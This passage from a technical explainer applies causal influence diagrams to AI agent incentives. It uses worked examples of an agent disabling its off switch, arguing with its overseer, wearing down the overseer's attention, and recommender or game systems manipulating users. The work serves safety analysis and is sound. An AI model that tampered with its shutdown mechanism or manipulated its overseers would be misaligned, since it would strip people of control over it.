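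Such a source must exist because the path runs through a requisite observation, which has an open path to the utility. When that open path contains colliders, the construction needs several sources. Suppose there are two, S₀ and S₁, and the utility is D × S₁. The agent sees O = X × S₀ and the product S₀ × S₁. From the product, the agent can tell only whether the two sources have the same sign. If X is 1, it can multiply its two observations to get S₀ × S₀ × S₁, which equals S₁. If X is 0, O is also 0, and S₁ is still equally likely to be 1 or −1. The same construction works for any number of colliders.

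The 2021 proof always gives the agent its advantage by setting X to the constant 1. This fails if X is itself the observation that should carry the source's value, since a constant carries no information. The agent must instead make X copy the source, as in the 2019 proof. The command in the task example is this kind of variable, so the agent gains only if the command follows the user's wish.

Everitt and colleagues knew of no earlier criterion more specific than Shachter's ancestor condition. Their theorem covers diagrams with one decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extended the first stage to several decisions by proving a complete criterion for which observations could be useful. That criterion does not cover the value of control.

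### Control for information and direct control

The two constructions match two reasons for wanting control that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues distinguish. An agent gains from *direct* control of X if a path from X to the utility avoids the decision. It gains from control *for information* if a path from X to the utility passes through the decision and control would make the agent's observations more useful. An agent can have both reasons to control the same variable.

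In the task example, the only directed path from the command to the utility passes through the decision, so the agent would gain from controlling the command only by getting better information. It could get some of that gain harmlessly by asking the user to repeat the request. The user's wish has an arrow straight to the utility, so the agent would gain from controlling the wish by making the user want the same thing every time. A real agent might approach this by nudging the user towards one kind of request. Both kinds of control are worth 0.2, so the value of control alone doesn't show which gain is harmful.

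The type of variable doesn't determine whether control would be worth anything either. The agent also observes the command in the off-switch diagram, but a second path, C → B → U, doesn't pass through the decision. With c = 1, control of the command is worth 0.4, and the agent would use it to make sure that the command never came.

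## Testing whether the agent can gain by influencing a variable through its own decision

In the switch example, the agent would gain as much from controlling the overseer's wish as from controlling the stop signal, but it cannot affect the wish. To find out what the agent could gain through its own decision, the analyst needs another test, which identifies variables that the decision affects and that in turn affect the agent's utility.

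Carey and colleagues introduced such a test in 2020 because they concluded that the 2019 definitions of intervention and observation incentives overstate the incentives that shape an agent's policy. Under those definitions, a chess program always has an incentive to control whether its opponent immediately resigns, even if it cannot cause the resignation, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even when the altitude sensors are beyond repair. Carey and colleagues kept the idea that a variable matters if changing it would change the agent's utility, but counted only the changes that the agent's own decision can produce.

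### Swapping the value of one variable

The new definition uses a nested potential response, also called a *nested counterfactual*. U_(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else responded to the agent's actual decision. For one draw of the random inputs, the analyst computes it as follows:

1. Let the agent follow its policy, which gives the actual decision.
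2. Find X_d, the value X would have taken with the same random inputs if the agent had chosen d.
3. Return to the actual decision, force X to the value X_d and calculate the utility. Variables downstream of X respond to the forced value, and all the others keep the values they had.

Averaging over the random inputs gives the expected value.

Carey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects attendance and, in turn, the students' test results. If the lecturer keeps the lecture offline, the nested counterfactual is the test result that would follow if only as many students came as would have come had it been online. It separates the effect of lower attendance from any other effect of putting the lecture online, such as giving students something to revise from.

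Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the same quantity by drawing the decision twice. The first copy is the actual decision, and the second has the value d and acts only through X. In the switch example, the first copy determines whether the agent loses c by tampering, and the second determines what happens to the stop signal.

If c = 1, the agent disables the switch. The table shows what it gets, and what it would get if the signal were the same as when the agent leaves the switch alone.

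| Overseer's wish W | Actual signal B | Actual utility U | Signal B_leave | Utility U_(B_leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (probability 0.6) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 (probability 0.4) | 0 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | 9 | | 5 |

In the second row, the agent loses 1 by tampering and the signal stops it anyway. This never actually happens, because disabling the switch always works, but the structural functions still determine the result.

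### The definition

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, under every optimal policy, there is an alternative decision d for which

E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

If the agent observes something before it decides, the analyst compares the two averages conditional on that observation, which Carey and colleagues call the decision context. In the switch example with c = 1, disabling the switch is the only optimal policy and the two averages, 5 and 9, differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the stop signal. There is none on the overseer's wish, which would have been the same whatever the agent did, so the average stays at 9 when W_leave is swapped in.

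Researchers who study mediation, the way one variable affects another through a third, call the difference between the two averages a *natural indirect effect*. It is how much changing the decision affects utility through X. Carey and colleagues point out that their definition amounts to requiring the average natural indirect effect to be nonzero under every optimal policy. In the switch example, the indirect effect is 4, the utility the agent gains through the signal by disabling the switch, whatever the cost c.

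The definition's condition must hold for *every* optimal policy, so a harmless alternative that is exactly as good removes the incentive. Suppose that, with c = 1, the agent can also hurry, which lowers its utility by 1 but lets it finish before any stop signal could take effect. Hurrying and disabling the switch both yield 9. An agent that always hurries gets 9 however the signal behaves, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the signal. But disabling the switch is still optimal, so an agent could learn to do it.

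The definition also compares averages. The faulty switch's signal is on for heads if the agent leaves the switch alone and on for tails if the agent disables it. With c = 1, the agent leaves the switch alone and gets 5 on average. It would still average 5 if the signal took the value it would have had under "disable", so the agent has no incentive to control the signal, even though disabling the switch would change the signal in every case. An agent that saw the coin first would have an incentive. After heads, it would disable the switch and get 9, but it would get −1 if the signal took the value it would have had with the switch left alone.

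### An incentive without tampering

If c = 5, the agent leaves the switch alone and gets 6. If it still left the switch alone but the signal took the value it would have had if the agent had disabled the switch, the agent would get 10, because the task would always finish and the agent would not have tampered. Since 10 differs from 6, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the signal. Its only optimal policy still never touches the switch, because tampering would gain it 4 through the signal but lose it 5 directly.

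The test therefore doesn't predict whether the agent will tamper. With c = 1, the swap lowers the agent's utility because the agent gains from its effect on the signal. With c = 5, the swap raises it because the agent gives up that gain to avoid the penalty. The definition covers both cases because it requires only that the two averages differ. In their overview, Everitt and colleagues say the incentive concerns variables that an agent is both able and willing to control. "Willing" fits the agent at c = 1 better than the one at c = 5, which would control the signal only if c were lower.

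The two cases differ in intent, a related concept. Carey describes a version of it from work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues. Roughly, an agent intends its effect on a variable if some worse policy would beat its actual policy once that effect was guaranteed. At c = 1, the agent disables the switch and gets 9. If the signal were sure to stay off anyway, leaving the switch alone would give 10, so the agent intended to keep the signal off. At c = 5, the agent leaves the switch alone and gets 6. If the signal were sure to follow the overseer's wish anyway, disabling the switch would give only 6 − 5 = 1, so the agent did not intend its effect on the signal.

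When c = 0, the agent disables the switch and gets 10. With the signal it would have received by leaving the switch alone, it would get only 6. The incentive is therefore present, as it is at every other cost.

### How the definition changed between versions

Carey and colleagues called the concept a "control incentive". In 2021, Everitt and colleagues renamed it an "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish it from control as a side effect, and changed the order of the conditions. Chapter 3 of Carey's 2024 thesis, an earlier version of a paper that the group rewrote in 2025, keeps the 2021 order and extends the definition from one variable to a set of variables.

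| Version | Order of the conditions | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues, 2020 | For every optimal policy, there is a context that can occur and an alternative decision for which the averages differ | One variable |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | In a given context, the averages differ under every optimal policy | One variable |
| Carey, 2024 | Same as 2021 | A set of variables |

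In the 2020 version, the context may vary from one optimal policy to the next. In the later versions, the analyst fixes the context first, which is more informative because the result is an incentive in that context. For example, if the agent sees the stop command before it decides and c = 5, it disables the switch when a command comes and leaves it alone otherwise.

- If a command has come, the agent gets 5. With the signal it would have had by leaving the switch alone, it would get −5, so the incentive is present.
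- If no command has come, the signal is off whatever the agent does. The agent gets 10 with or without the swap, so there is no incentive.

Despite the different order, the two versions agree on whether there is an incentive in at least one context. Suppose that in every context some optimal policy shows no difference between the averages. We can combine these policies into one that, in each context, follows the policy with no difference there. The combined policy is also optimal, because with only one decision a policy is optimal exactly when it does best in each context that can occur. It shows no difference in any context, since the comparison in one context doesn't depend on what the agent would do in another. The incentive is then absent under the 2020 definition too.

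The 2021 and 2024 definitions don't specify whether the condition must hold for some alternative decision d or for every d. It can't be every d, because if an agent always makes the same decision in a context, setting d equal to that decision changes nothing, so such an agent would never have an incentive. That leaves two readings, which differ in the switch example at c = 4. There, leaving the switch alone and disabling it both yield 6, so every policy is optimal.

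| Policy | Utility | Signal as under "disable" | Signal as under "leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Always disable | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Each optimal policy has an alternative decision that makes a difference, but that decision differs between policies. A policy that randomises between the two decisions also shows a difference. The incentive is therefore present if d may depend on the policy, as in the 2020 definition, and absent if a single d has to work for every optimal policy. The 2020 definition seems better here, since the incentive is present at costs just below and just above 4, and the only change at 4 is that the agent becomes indifferent.

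Extending the test to sets of variables matters when the agent has blocked the same outcome in more than one way. Suppose the agent is stopped only if two signals, B₁ and B₂, are both on, and it can disable both with an action that lowers its utility by 1. It does so and gets 9. If only one signal behaved as it would have without tampering, the other would still be off and the agent would still get 9, so there is no instrumental control incentive on either signal alone. If both behaved as they would have without tampering, the agent would get 5, so there is an incentive on the pair. An analyst who has the numbers should therefore test such signals together as well as one at a time.

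### The graphical test

Without the numbers, the analyst can use a simple rule. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X:

D → … → X → … → U

In the switch diagram, the path D → B → U runs from the agent's decision through the stop signal to its utility, so the agent may have an incentive to control the signal. The overseer's wish also has a directed path to the utility, W → B → U, but no path leads from the decision to the wish, so the test rules out an incentive to control the wish.

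If the agent can argue with its overseer, the diagram gains the arrow D → W, and the test no longer rules out an incentive to influence the overseer's wish. In the earlier example of this case, the agent gets 8 by arguing. It would get only 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 if it argued but the wish stayed as it would have been without the argument, so the agent can have a real incentive to change the wish.

Carey applies the test to the recommender system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. Only the clicks and the user's influenced opinions lie on a directed path from the choice of posts to the utility. The system might gain by influencing the user's opinions with posts that provoke strong emotions, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

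This test doesn't require the minimal reduction that the value-of-control test uses. The diagram has no cycles, so a directed path that starts at the decision can't return to it through an information link. Adding or deleting information links therefore never changes the test's result. In a particular model, however, what the agent observes can create or remove an incentive, as in the example of the agent that sees the coin.

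### Why the test is sound

If no directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node, then either no directed path leads from the decision to X or none leads from X to a utility node. If both paths existed, together they would form a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

- If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision can't affect X. For every draw of the random inputs, X_d equals the actual value of X, so the swap replaces X with the value it already had.
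- If no path leads from X to a utility node, the swap may change X, but no change in X can affect the utility.

Either way, U_(X_d) equals U for every draw of the random inputs, so the averages are equal in every context, for every d and under every policy. No model with the diagram can therefore have the incentive. The proof uses the fact that a variable can only respond to changes in its ancestors, which Carey and colleagues take from earlier work by Galles and Pearl. One can prove this fact by going through the variables in causal order, because a variable's value stays the same if none of the inputs to its function has changed.

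Carey's proof for a set of variables first discards the members that the decision can't affect, since the swap doesn't change them. By assumption, none of the remaining members has a directed path to a utility node, so the swap can't affect the utility through them. In the printed proof, the remaining variables are called "non-descendants" of the utility. This should be "non-ancestors", because by convention utility nodes have no descendants.

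### Why the test is complete

For the other direction, suppose the diagram has a directed path D → Z₁ → Z₂ → … → U, and X is one of the variables on it. Carey and colleagues construct a model with this diagram in which the agent has the incentive. Every variable takes the value 0 or 1. Each variable on the path from Z₁ to U copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is always 0.

The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which yields a utility of 1. If the agent had chosen 0, X would have been 0. If X is set to that value while the agent still chooses 1, every later variable copies the 0 and the utility falls from 1 to 0. Because the utility changes, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

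Any other arrows in the diagram, such as the one from the decision straight to the utility in the switch example, have no effect in the constructed model. For a set of variables, Carey uses the member that comes last on the path. Any earlier members also take the value 0, but the utility receives the value copied from the last member.

The proof also shows that the theorem's graphical test is the same on both readings of d. The constructed model has one optimal policy, so one alternative decision is enough, and the soundness proof holds for every d.

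Copying is enough here, unlike in the proof for value of control, because X is downstream of the decision, so the path from X to the utility can't pass through the decision.

### Comparing the two tests

Every variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the test for value of control. If a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node, the part after X can't contain the decision, because that would create a cycle. The minimal reduction removes only arrows into the decision, so this part of the path survives and X passes the value-of-control test. The reverse isn't true, because the overseer's wish in the switch diagram passes only the value-of-control test. An analyst can therefore run the value-of-control test first and then look for a path from the decision only to the variables that pass.

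An agent with an instrumental control incentive on a variable doesn't necessarily gain from more control over it in a particular situation. The table lists five cases computed from the two definitions. The comparison of models is derived from those definitions and is not a published theorem.

| Model | Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, c = 1 | Stop signal | 1 | Yes (9 against 5) |
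| Switch, c = 1 | Overseer's wish | 1 | No (9 against 9) |
| Switch, c = 0 | Stop signal | 0 | Yes (10 against 6) |
| Faulty coin switch, c = 1 | Stop signal | 5 | No (5 against 5) |
| Switch, c = 1, overseer never wants a stop | Stop signal | 0 | No (10 against 10) |

The two measures differ at c = 0 because value of control measures what the agent would gain from *more* control than it has, while the instrumental control incentive concerns the influence it already has. With the faulty coin switch, the agent would gain 5 from full control of the signal, but it gains nothing on average from its existing influence.

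The two results are consistent because a diagram admits an incentive if any one of its models has it. The switch diagram admits a positive value of control for the signal because the value is positive in some of its models, such as the one with c = 1. This holds even if the true cost is 0. An analyst who works only from the diagram can treat the variables with an instrumental control incentive as a subset of those with a positive value of control. Once the analyst fills in the numbers, they still need to check for an instrumental control incentive when the value of control is zero. An agent with free access to its off switch has an instrumental control incentive and a value of control of zero.

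## Deciding how much a positive or negative result proves

If no directed path runs from the agent's decision through the stop signal to its utility, the analyst can rule out an instrumental control incentive on the signal for every set of numbers that fits the diagram. Finding a path proves only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, and the real system may not have those numbers.

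### When there is no path

A negative result is only as reliable as the diagram, but it doesn't depend on the agent being optimal. The soundness proof for instrumental control incentives covers every policy, so even a badly trained agent can't gain by influencing the signal.

The negative result for value of control depends on optimal behaviour, because the proof assumes the agent ignores observations it doesn't need. In the task example, suppose the log line sometimes garbles the user's command and a poorly trained agent reads only the log. That agent would do better if it could correct the log, even though the test rules out any value in controlling it.

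Even a correct negative result doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the switch alone. Suppose developers train the agent when disabling the switch carries a penalty of 1, and then rewire the switch so that it can't be disabled. The diagram of the new system has no arrow from D to B, so the test correctly rules out the incentive. But the agent, still following its old policy, tries to disable the switch and averages 5 instead of 6. Carey points out that an instrumental control incentive is defined on a model of reality, while intent is defined on a model of the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes it can block the signal may therefore intend to block it without having the incentive.

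### When there is a path

The switch diagram still fits if the overseer never wants to stop the agent. The test then flags the stop signal, although the agent gains nothing by influencing it.

A test that uses only the arrows cannot avoid this false alarm, because the same arrows also describe an overseer who wants a stop 40 per cent of the time. The analyst needs another fact about the overseer. An analyst who is certain of that fact can drop W from the diagram and draw B as a constant with no arrows into it. The test then rules out the incentive, but this result holds only if the overseer never changes their mind.

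Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it. He suggests that a proof might resemble an older result that variables not d-separated in a graph are dependent in almost all models. The switch example fits this pattern. If the overseer wants a stop with probability p and a stopped agent gets utility s, the agent's influence on the signal changes its expected utility by p × (10 − s). This is zero only if p is exactly 0 or s is exactly 10, which would almost never happen if p and s were drawn at random.

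Designers don't draw their numbers at random, though. The adjusted utility that Soares and colleagues tried, which Carey calls utility indifference, here amounts to setting s to exactly 10. A proof about almost all models would be weak evidence about a system deliberately built to be an exception.

### Strength, direction and cost

A real incentive can also be too weak to matter. With s = 0, the agent gains 0.01 from keeping the signal off if the overseer wants a stop once in a thousand cases, and 4 if the overseer wants one 40 per cent of the time. The diagram is the same in both cases. The overview by Everitt and colleagues describes graphical analysis as making only a binary distinction, and leaves measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

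The test also doesn't show whether the agent would try to prevent a stop or cause one. Suppose the agent has a third option, setting off the stop signal itself, and that this and disabling the switch each reduce its reward by 1. The table compares an agent that gets 0 when stopped with one that gets 20, perhaps because its designers overcompensated it for being stopped.

| Payoff if stopped | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Set off the signal | Optimal decision |
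|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −1 | Disable the switch |
| 20 | 14 | 9 | 19 | Set off the signal |

Both agents have an instrumental control incentive on the signal, and their diagrams are identical. One prevents the overseer from stopping it, and the other stops itself when the overseer wants it to continue.

A positive result also leaves out how much the agent would lose by tampering. The agent that loses 1 by disabling the switch and the agent that loses 5 both have the incentive, but only the first would tamper.

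An analyst can sometimes measure the strength of an incentive without knowing the structural functions. In the switch example with c = 1, two experiments are enough:

- Make the agent leave the switch alone and count how often the signal comes on. The answer is 40 per cent of cases.
- Make the agent disable the switch, force the signal on or off, and record the utility. The agent gets −1 with the signal on and 9 with it off.

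The weighted average is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 9 = 5. Subtracting it from the actual utility of 9 gives an indirect effect of 4, without using the structural functions.

This method can fail if the agent's decision changes the overseer's wish and that wish also affects the agent's utility by another route, such as a rating. To isolate the effect through the signal, the analyst would generally need to know how an overseer's wish after hearing the agent's argument relates to the wish the same overseer would have had without hearing it. No experiment can observe both wishes. Carey calls such quantities cross-world queries and concludes that measuring the strength of incentives from realistic data will require either extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

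### Agents that decide more than once

The theorems for both tests assume a single decision. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues write that the single-decision setting includes supervised learning, bandit problems (in which an agent repeatedly picks from a set of options with uncertain rewards) and the choice of a whole policy for a longer task. An agent with an off switch usually acts many times, often among people and other systems that also make decisions. The overview by Everitt and colleagues describes two ways to apply the single-decision analysis in these settings.

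An analysis can assume that every decision except one follows a fixed policy, but real policies adapt. Most of the incentive definitions involve a hypothetical change, such as giving the agent a new observation, and other decision-makers might respond to that change. If the overseer's behaviour is fixed and c = 5, an agent that sees the stop command in time to block it averages 8, compared with 6 for an agent that doesn't. But an overseer who knows that the agent will see and block every command may refuse to start the task. The agent then gets 0, so the extra information lowers its average by 6 instead of raising it by 2.

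The other way is to treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, made before anything happens. This works only if there is a single agent, and the result no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. Suppose the agent takes an action A₁ that can influence the overseer's command C, then reads the command and takes a second action A₂, which determines its utility U (A₁ → C → A₂ → U). An analyst who tests A₁ while holding the rule for choosing A₂ fixed finds a possible incentive to control the command. Testing A₂ with the rule for A₁ fixed rules out that incentive, because the command comes before A₂. An analyst who treats the policy as one decision also finds a possible incentive, but can't tell that only A₁ needs safeguards.

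### An actor that follows its critic

Analyzing one component of an actor-critic system while holding the other fixed can hide an incentive. The critic learns to predict each action's reward, and the actor learns to choose the action the critic scores highest. Suppose such a system controls the agent in the switch example with c = 1. After training, the critic scores leaving the switch alone at 6 and disabling it at 9, so the actor disables it.

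If the analyst uses the critic's score as the actor's utility, the diagram has no arrow from the stop signal to that utility, because the critic assigned its scores before the actor made its decision. The signal still affects the reward, but the actor's score would be 9 even if the signal behaved as it would have with the switch left alone. The single-decision test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on the signal.

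The actor nevertheless behaves as though it had one. If engineers rewire the switch so that disabling it no longer works, the average reward for trying falls to 5. Once the critic has learned this, it lowers its score to 5 and the actor leaves the switch alone. The actor was disabling the switch because doing so affected the signal, but that effect runs through the critic's training, and the diagram treats the trained critic as fixed.

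Adding the critic to the diagram as a second agent doesn't solve the problem. Carey considers this for a Q-learner, a program that estimates the reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. He gives the estimator its own objective of keeping its estimate close to the actual reward. The state the program influences now has a path to the estimator's objective, but still none to the objective of the part that chooses actions, so the test flags the same variables as before.

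Everitt and colleagues' condition for safely using the single-decision test, taken from the group's work on identifying agents, is that no other *mechanism* adapts to the change the analyst is considering. A mechanism is the rule that determines a variable, and it can be a policy that another component has learned. A fixed sensor would meet this condition, but the actor-critic system does not, because the critic's scoring rule adapts when the switch changes. Analysts might also use mechanisms to decide which variables to treat as decisions, but Carey notes that the answer would then depend on which variables they count as mechanisms.

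Strategic behaviour by others can make the single-agent result a false positive or a false negative. Suppose the agent can send a message that tells the overseer nothing useful. If the analyst draws the overseer as a structure node, the diagram allows an overseer who obeys every message, so the test flags an incentive to control the overseer's response. An overseer with sensible goals would ignore the message, and a test that accounted for those goals might rule the incentive out. An overseer who studies the agent's policy before deployment may also respond to the policy itself, and the original diagram need not include a path for this influence. Carey leaves a full analysis of settings with several agents to future work.

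### Four definitions for several decisions

Carey extends the definitions to a single agent with several decisions by filling in a policy for every decision except the one under examination. This produces a single-decision model, in which the analyst can check for the incentive. The answer can depend on the policy the analyst fills in, so Carey defines four kinds of incentive, labelled with "A" for all and "E" for exists.

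His example is a lock with the combination 9, 9. The agent chooses one digit and then another, the lock stores each choice, and the agent gets 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table concerns the agent's incentive, at its second decision, to control the second stored digit.

| Kind of incentive | Policies under which it must be present | Present in the lock example |
|---|---|---|
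| A-pre-optimal | Every policy | No |
| A-optimal | Every optimal policy | Yes |
| E-optimal | At least one optimal policy | Yes |
| E-pre-optimal | At least one policy | Yes |

If the agent starts with 9, it has to store a second 9 to open the lock, so it has the incentive. If it starts with 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so it has no incentive. Every optimal policy starts with 9, so the incentive is A-optimal. It isn't A-pre-optimal, because a policy that starts with 8 removes it.

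Tampering with an off switch can have the same structure. Suppose the agent must unlock a console before it can disable the switch, and each step lowers its reward by 0.5. The optimal policy does both and gets a total reward of 9. An agent that hasn't yet learned to unlock the console has no incentive to influence the signal at its next decision, because nothing it does there can affect the signal. Developers who examine the agent partway through training could therefore find no incentive at that decision, then find one there after the agent learns to unlock the console.

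Each kind of incentive in the table implies the kinds below it, since an optimal policy always exists in these models and is a policy. A test that rules out the weakest kind, the E-pre-optimal incentive, therefore rules out all four. Carey shows that the single-decision test can rule out the weakest kind. The analyst redraws every other decision as an ordinary variable and looks for a directed path from the remaining decision through X to the utility. If no such path exists, no policy for the other decisions can create an instrumental control incentive on X at that decision.

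Carey proves only that this extended test is sound. Whether it is also complete depends on the kind of incentive. This follows from the definitions but is not a published theorem.

The test is complete for the two E kinds. The copying model from the single-decision proof still works if the other decisions on the path copy what they observe. That policy is optimal because it earns the highest possible utility, and it creates the incentive.

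For the two A kinds, the test can flag a variable when no choice of numbers would justify it. Suppose the agent writes itself a note, reads it, and then presses one of two buttons, and only the button affects its utility. The test flags the note because a path runs from the writing decision through the note and the button to the utility. But every model with this diagram has an optimal policy that presses the better button regardless of the note. The note doesn't matter under that policy, so the incentive can't be present under every optimal policy.

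The table lists what researchers have proved about each graphical criterion.

| Question | One decision | Several decisions, one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which observations could be useful? | Sound and complete | Sound and complete for soluble diagrams |
| Could control of X have value? | Sound and complete | Not covered by the results above |
| Could there be an instrumental control incentive on X? | Sound and complete | Sound for all four kinds |

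The complete criterion for observations in the last column comes from van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt. Roughly, a diagram is soluble if the agent can work out its best later decisions without knowing what rule it followed at earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can do this. An agent whose memory is wiped between steps may not be able to, because the best response to a note it finds can depend on the rule it used when writing the note. The proof uses transformations that preserve a diagram's structure, and collections of paths along which information and control can flow. No complete criterion is known yet for diagrams that aren't soluble, but Carey proves that observations can be useful in many cases where the strongest existing criterion couldn't rule this out.

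### Agents that are not quite optimal

A positive result can mislead if the agent isn't optimal. At c = 3.9, disabling the switch earns 6.1 and leaving it alone earns 6, so an agent with noisy training might never learn that tampering earns more. At c = 4.1, disabling earns 5.9, and the same agent might tamper anyway because it loses only 0.1. The optimal decision changes at c = 4, but a real agent's behaviour is likely to change more gradually. Everitt and colleagues describe incentives as only some of the forces that shape behaviour, and list computational constraints, the learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment among the others.

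The analysis also requires more causal knowledge than developers often have. The agent itself might supply some of it. In his thesis, Carey takes a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt to imply that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. He doubts that this will help much at present. Real systems don't adapt to every possible change, so they may lack a full causal model, and whatever they have learned is spread across thousands or millions of weights that designers can't easily read. The thesis contains no experiments with AI systems, and Carey says that only a handful of later works have tried to use incentive concepts in practice.

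The missing strengths matter a lot for an off switch. In his own analysis of shutdown, Carey found that safety depended on exactly how the agent responded to instructions and how the overseer responded to the agent, and an arrow doesn't settle either of these. He recommends that researchers start from a safety problem, such as keeping control of a system, and use the graphical criteria where they help, instead of developing incentive concepts first and then looking for uses.

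## Checking for side effects that the control test does not detect

An agent can change a variable without gaining anything from the change. A correct negative result from the control test doesn't rule this out, because the test covers only effects that reach the agent's utility through that variable. An analyst who wants to protect an overseer therefore has to check for side effects separately.

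### The matchmaking example

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection to a redesign that Carey and colleagues proposed in 2020 for a system that recommends posts. The redesigned system predicts what the user would have clicked if their opinions had not changed, so no path leads from the influenced opinions to the utility. Armstrong and Gorman apply the same redesign to a mobile game in which an AI system picks a newcomer's opponent and tries to make the newcomer spend money. One tactic, taken from a patent, is to match the newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, blames the loss on not having the weapon, and buys it. The system has a control incentive on the newcomer's ranking of the weapons, and the redesign predicts purchases as if that ranking had not changed.

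The redesign works in the first case. The game has a plain sword and a flashy, more expensive one that is no better, and the newcomer knows this from the start. With the original ranking, the newcomer would buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent they met, so the system's expected income is the same for both matches. The system therefore has no incentive to choose the manipulative match, though it might still do so because the two are tied.

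Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. A newcomer who loses to a mace ranks it higher and also starts learning to use one. The table also includes invented prices of 5 for the sword and 20 for the mace.

| Case | Newcomer's ranking | Weapon the newcomer is learning | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent carries a sword | Equal | Sword | 5 |
| Opponent carries a mace | Mace higher | Mace | 20 |
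| Case the redesigned system must predict | Equal | Mace | Never observed |

Two rules fit the observed cases equally well. Newcomers may buy the weapon they rank highest, choosing the cheaper one in a tie, or they may buy the weapon they are learning to use. The system should predict 5 in the last row under the first rule and 20 under the second. If it has learned the second rule, it keeps matching newcomers with mace players, and the newcomers' rankings keep shifting towards the mace, even though the ranking no longer has any path to the system's objective.

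### The reply and the change of name

In a comment under the post, Carey and colleagues agreed that an agent without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect of pursuing its real objective, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They said the concept captures only the agent's instrumental goals, which is why they had added "instrumental" to its name.

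Another commenter worked through an example in which a recommender suggests five posts in a row. A user clicks on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post 40 per cent of the time, but after reading one they click on every later one. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average and five cat posts bring about 0.97, so a system that maximises clicks shows panda posts. The redesigned system ignores the user's change of opinion and calculates an average of only 0.66 clicks for panda posts, so it shows cat posts.

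This result depends on the user's initial tastes. If the user followed the first panda link 60 per cent of the time, the expected number of clicks from pandas would be 1.38, so the redesigned system would show them. The user's opinions would then change just as much as under the original design. Carey likewise notes that persuasive videos may be the ones a user would click on anyway.

### Impact incentives

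Carey's thesis defines a concept for such effects. It compares the agent's optimal behaviour with a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing or following a trusted routine. The analyst chooses a distance δ, which is zero when two values are equal, and a threshold c. There is an *impact incentive* on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c

where π′ is the baseline policy, and X_π and X_π′ are the values of X under the two policies with the same random inputs. The condition doesn't mention how X affects utility, so it covers both means and side effects.

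The printed definition has two slips. It restricts X to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This would rule out every impact, and it contradicts the theorem that follows. The definition also combines an average with a condition on "some assignment" of the random inputs, but fixing the inputs leaves nothing to average. The calculations below use the average.

A diagram with one decision D admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node U are both downstream of D. They can be on separate branches, so the edges D → X and D → U are enough, whereas the control test requires X to be on a path from D to U.

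The proof takes each direction in turn:

- If X isn't downstream of the decision, it has the same value under every policy, so the distance is zero.
- If no utility node is downstream of the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline. At least one optimal policy therefore has a distance of zero.
- If both are downstream, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let every variable on the paths to X and U copy it. The only optimal decision is 1, which makes X equal to 1. Under a baseline that always chooses 0, X is 0, so the distance is positive.

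If the agent's decision affects its utility at all, this test flags every variable the decision can affect, even the electricity the agent uses. So most of the work is choosing a baseline, a distance measure and a threshold that separate harmful changes from trivial ones.

Depending on the baseline, an agent can also have a control incentive on a variable without having any impact on it. In the switch example with a tampering cost of 5, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the stop signal but leaves the switch alone, so it has no impact on the signal relative to a baseline of leaving the switch alone.

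### An overseer whose attention wears down

Suppose an agent can do a task in many small steps or a few large ones, and each step sends the overseer an automatic alert. Small steps lead to fewer mistakes, so they give the agent a utility of 10, while large steps give it 9. After the task, the overseer reviews the work and decides whether the agent may start another. The agent's utility covers only the current task. The overseer is attentive at the review (A = 1) 90 per cent of the time after large steps but only 40 per cent after small ones, because the extra alerts have tired them.

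The diagram has the arrows D → U, D → A and A → R, where D is the agent's decision, U is its utility, A is the overseer's attention and R is the review. No path leads from A to U, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the overseer's attention, and controlling it would not increase the agent's utility. The optimal agent still takes small steps and leaves the overseer inattentive in 60 per cent of cases. The impact test flags A because A and U are both downstream of D.

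With large steps as the baseline, the distance can be defined as 1 if the overseer's attention differs between the two policies and 0 otherwise. If alerts only ever reduce attention, the average distance is 0.5. If some overseers become more attentive when they receive more alerts, it could be as high as 0.7. No experiment can determine the average distance, because it is another cross-world query. Carey suggests instead comparing the variable's distributions under the two policies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here the divergence is about 0.75, and the analyst can calculate it from the 90 and 40 per cent figures alone.

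The result also depends on whether the agent's utility includes later tasks. If it does, the agent may benefit from an inattentive overseer, who may let it continue when an attentive one would not. The diagram then has the path D → A → R → U, and the control test also flags the overseer's attention.

### Penalising impact

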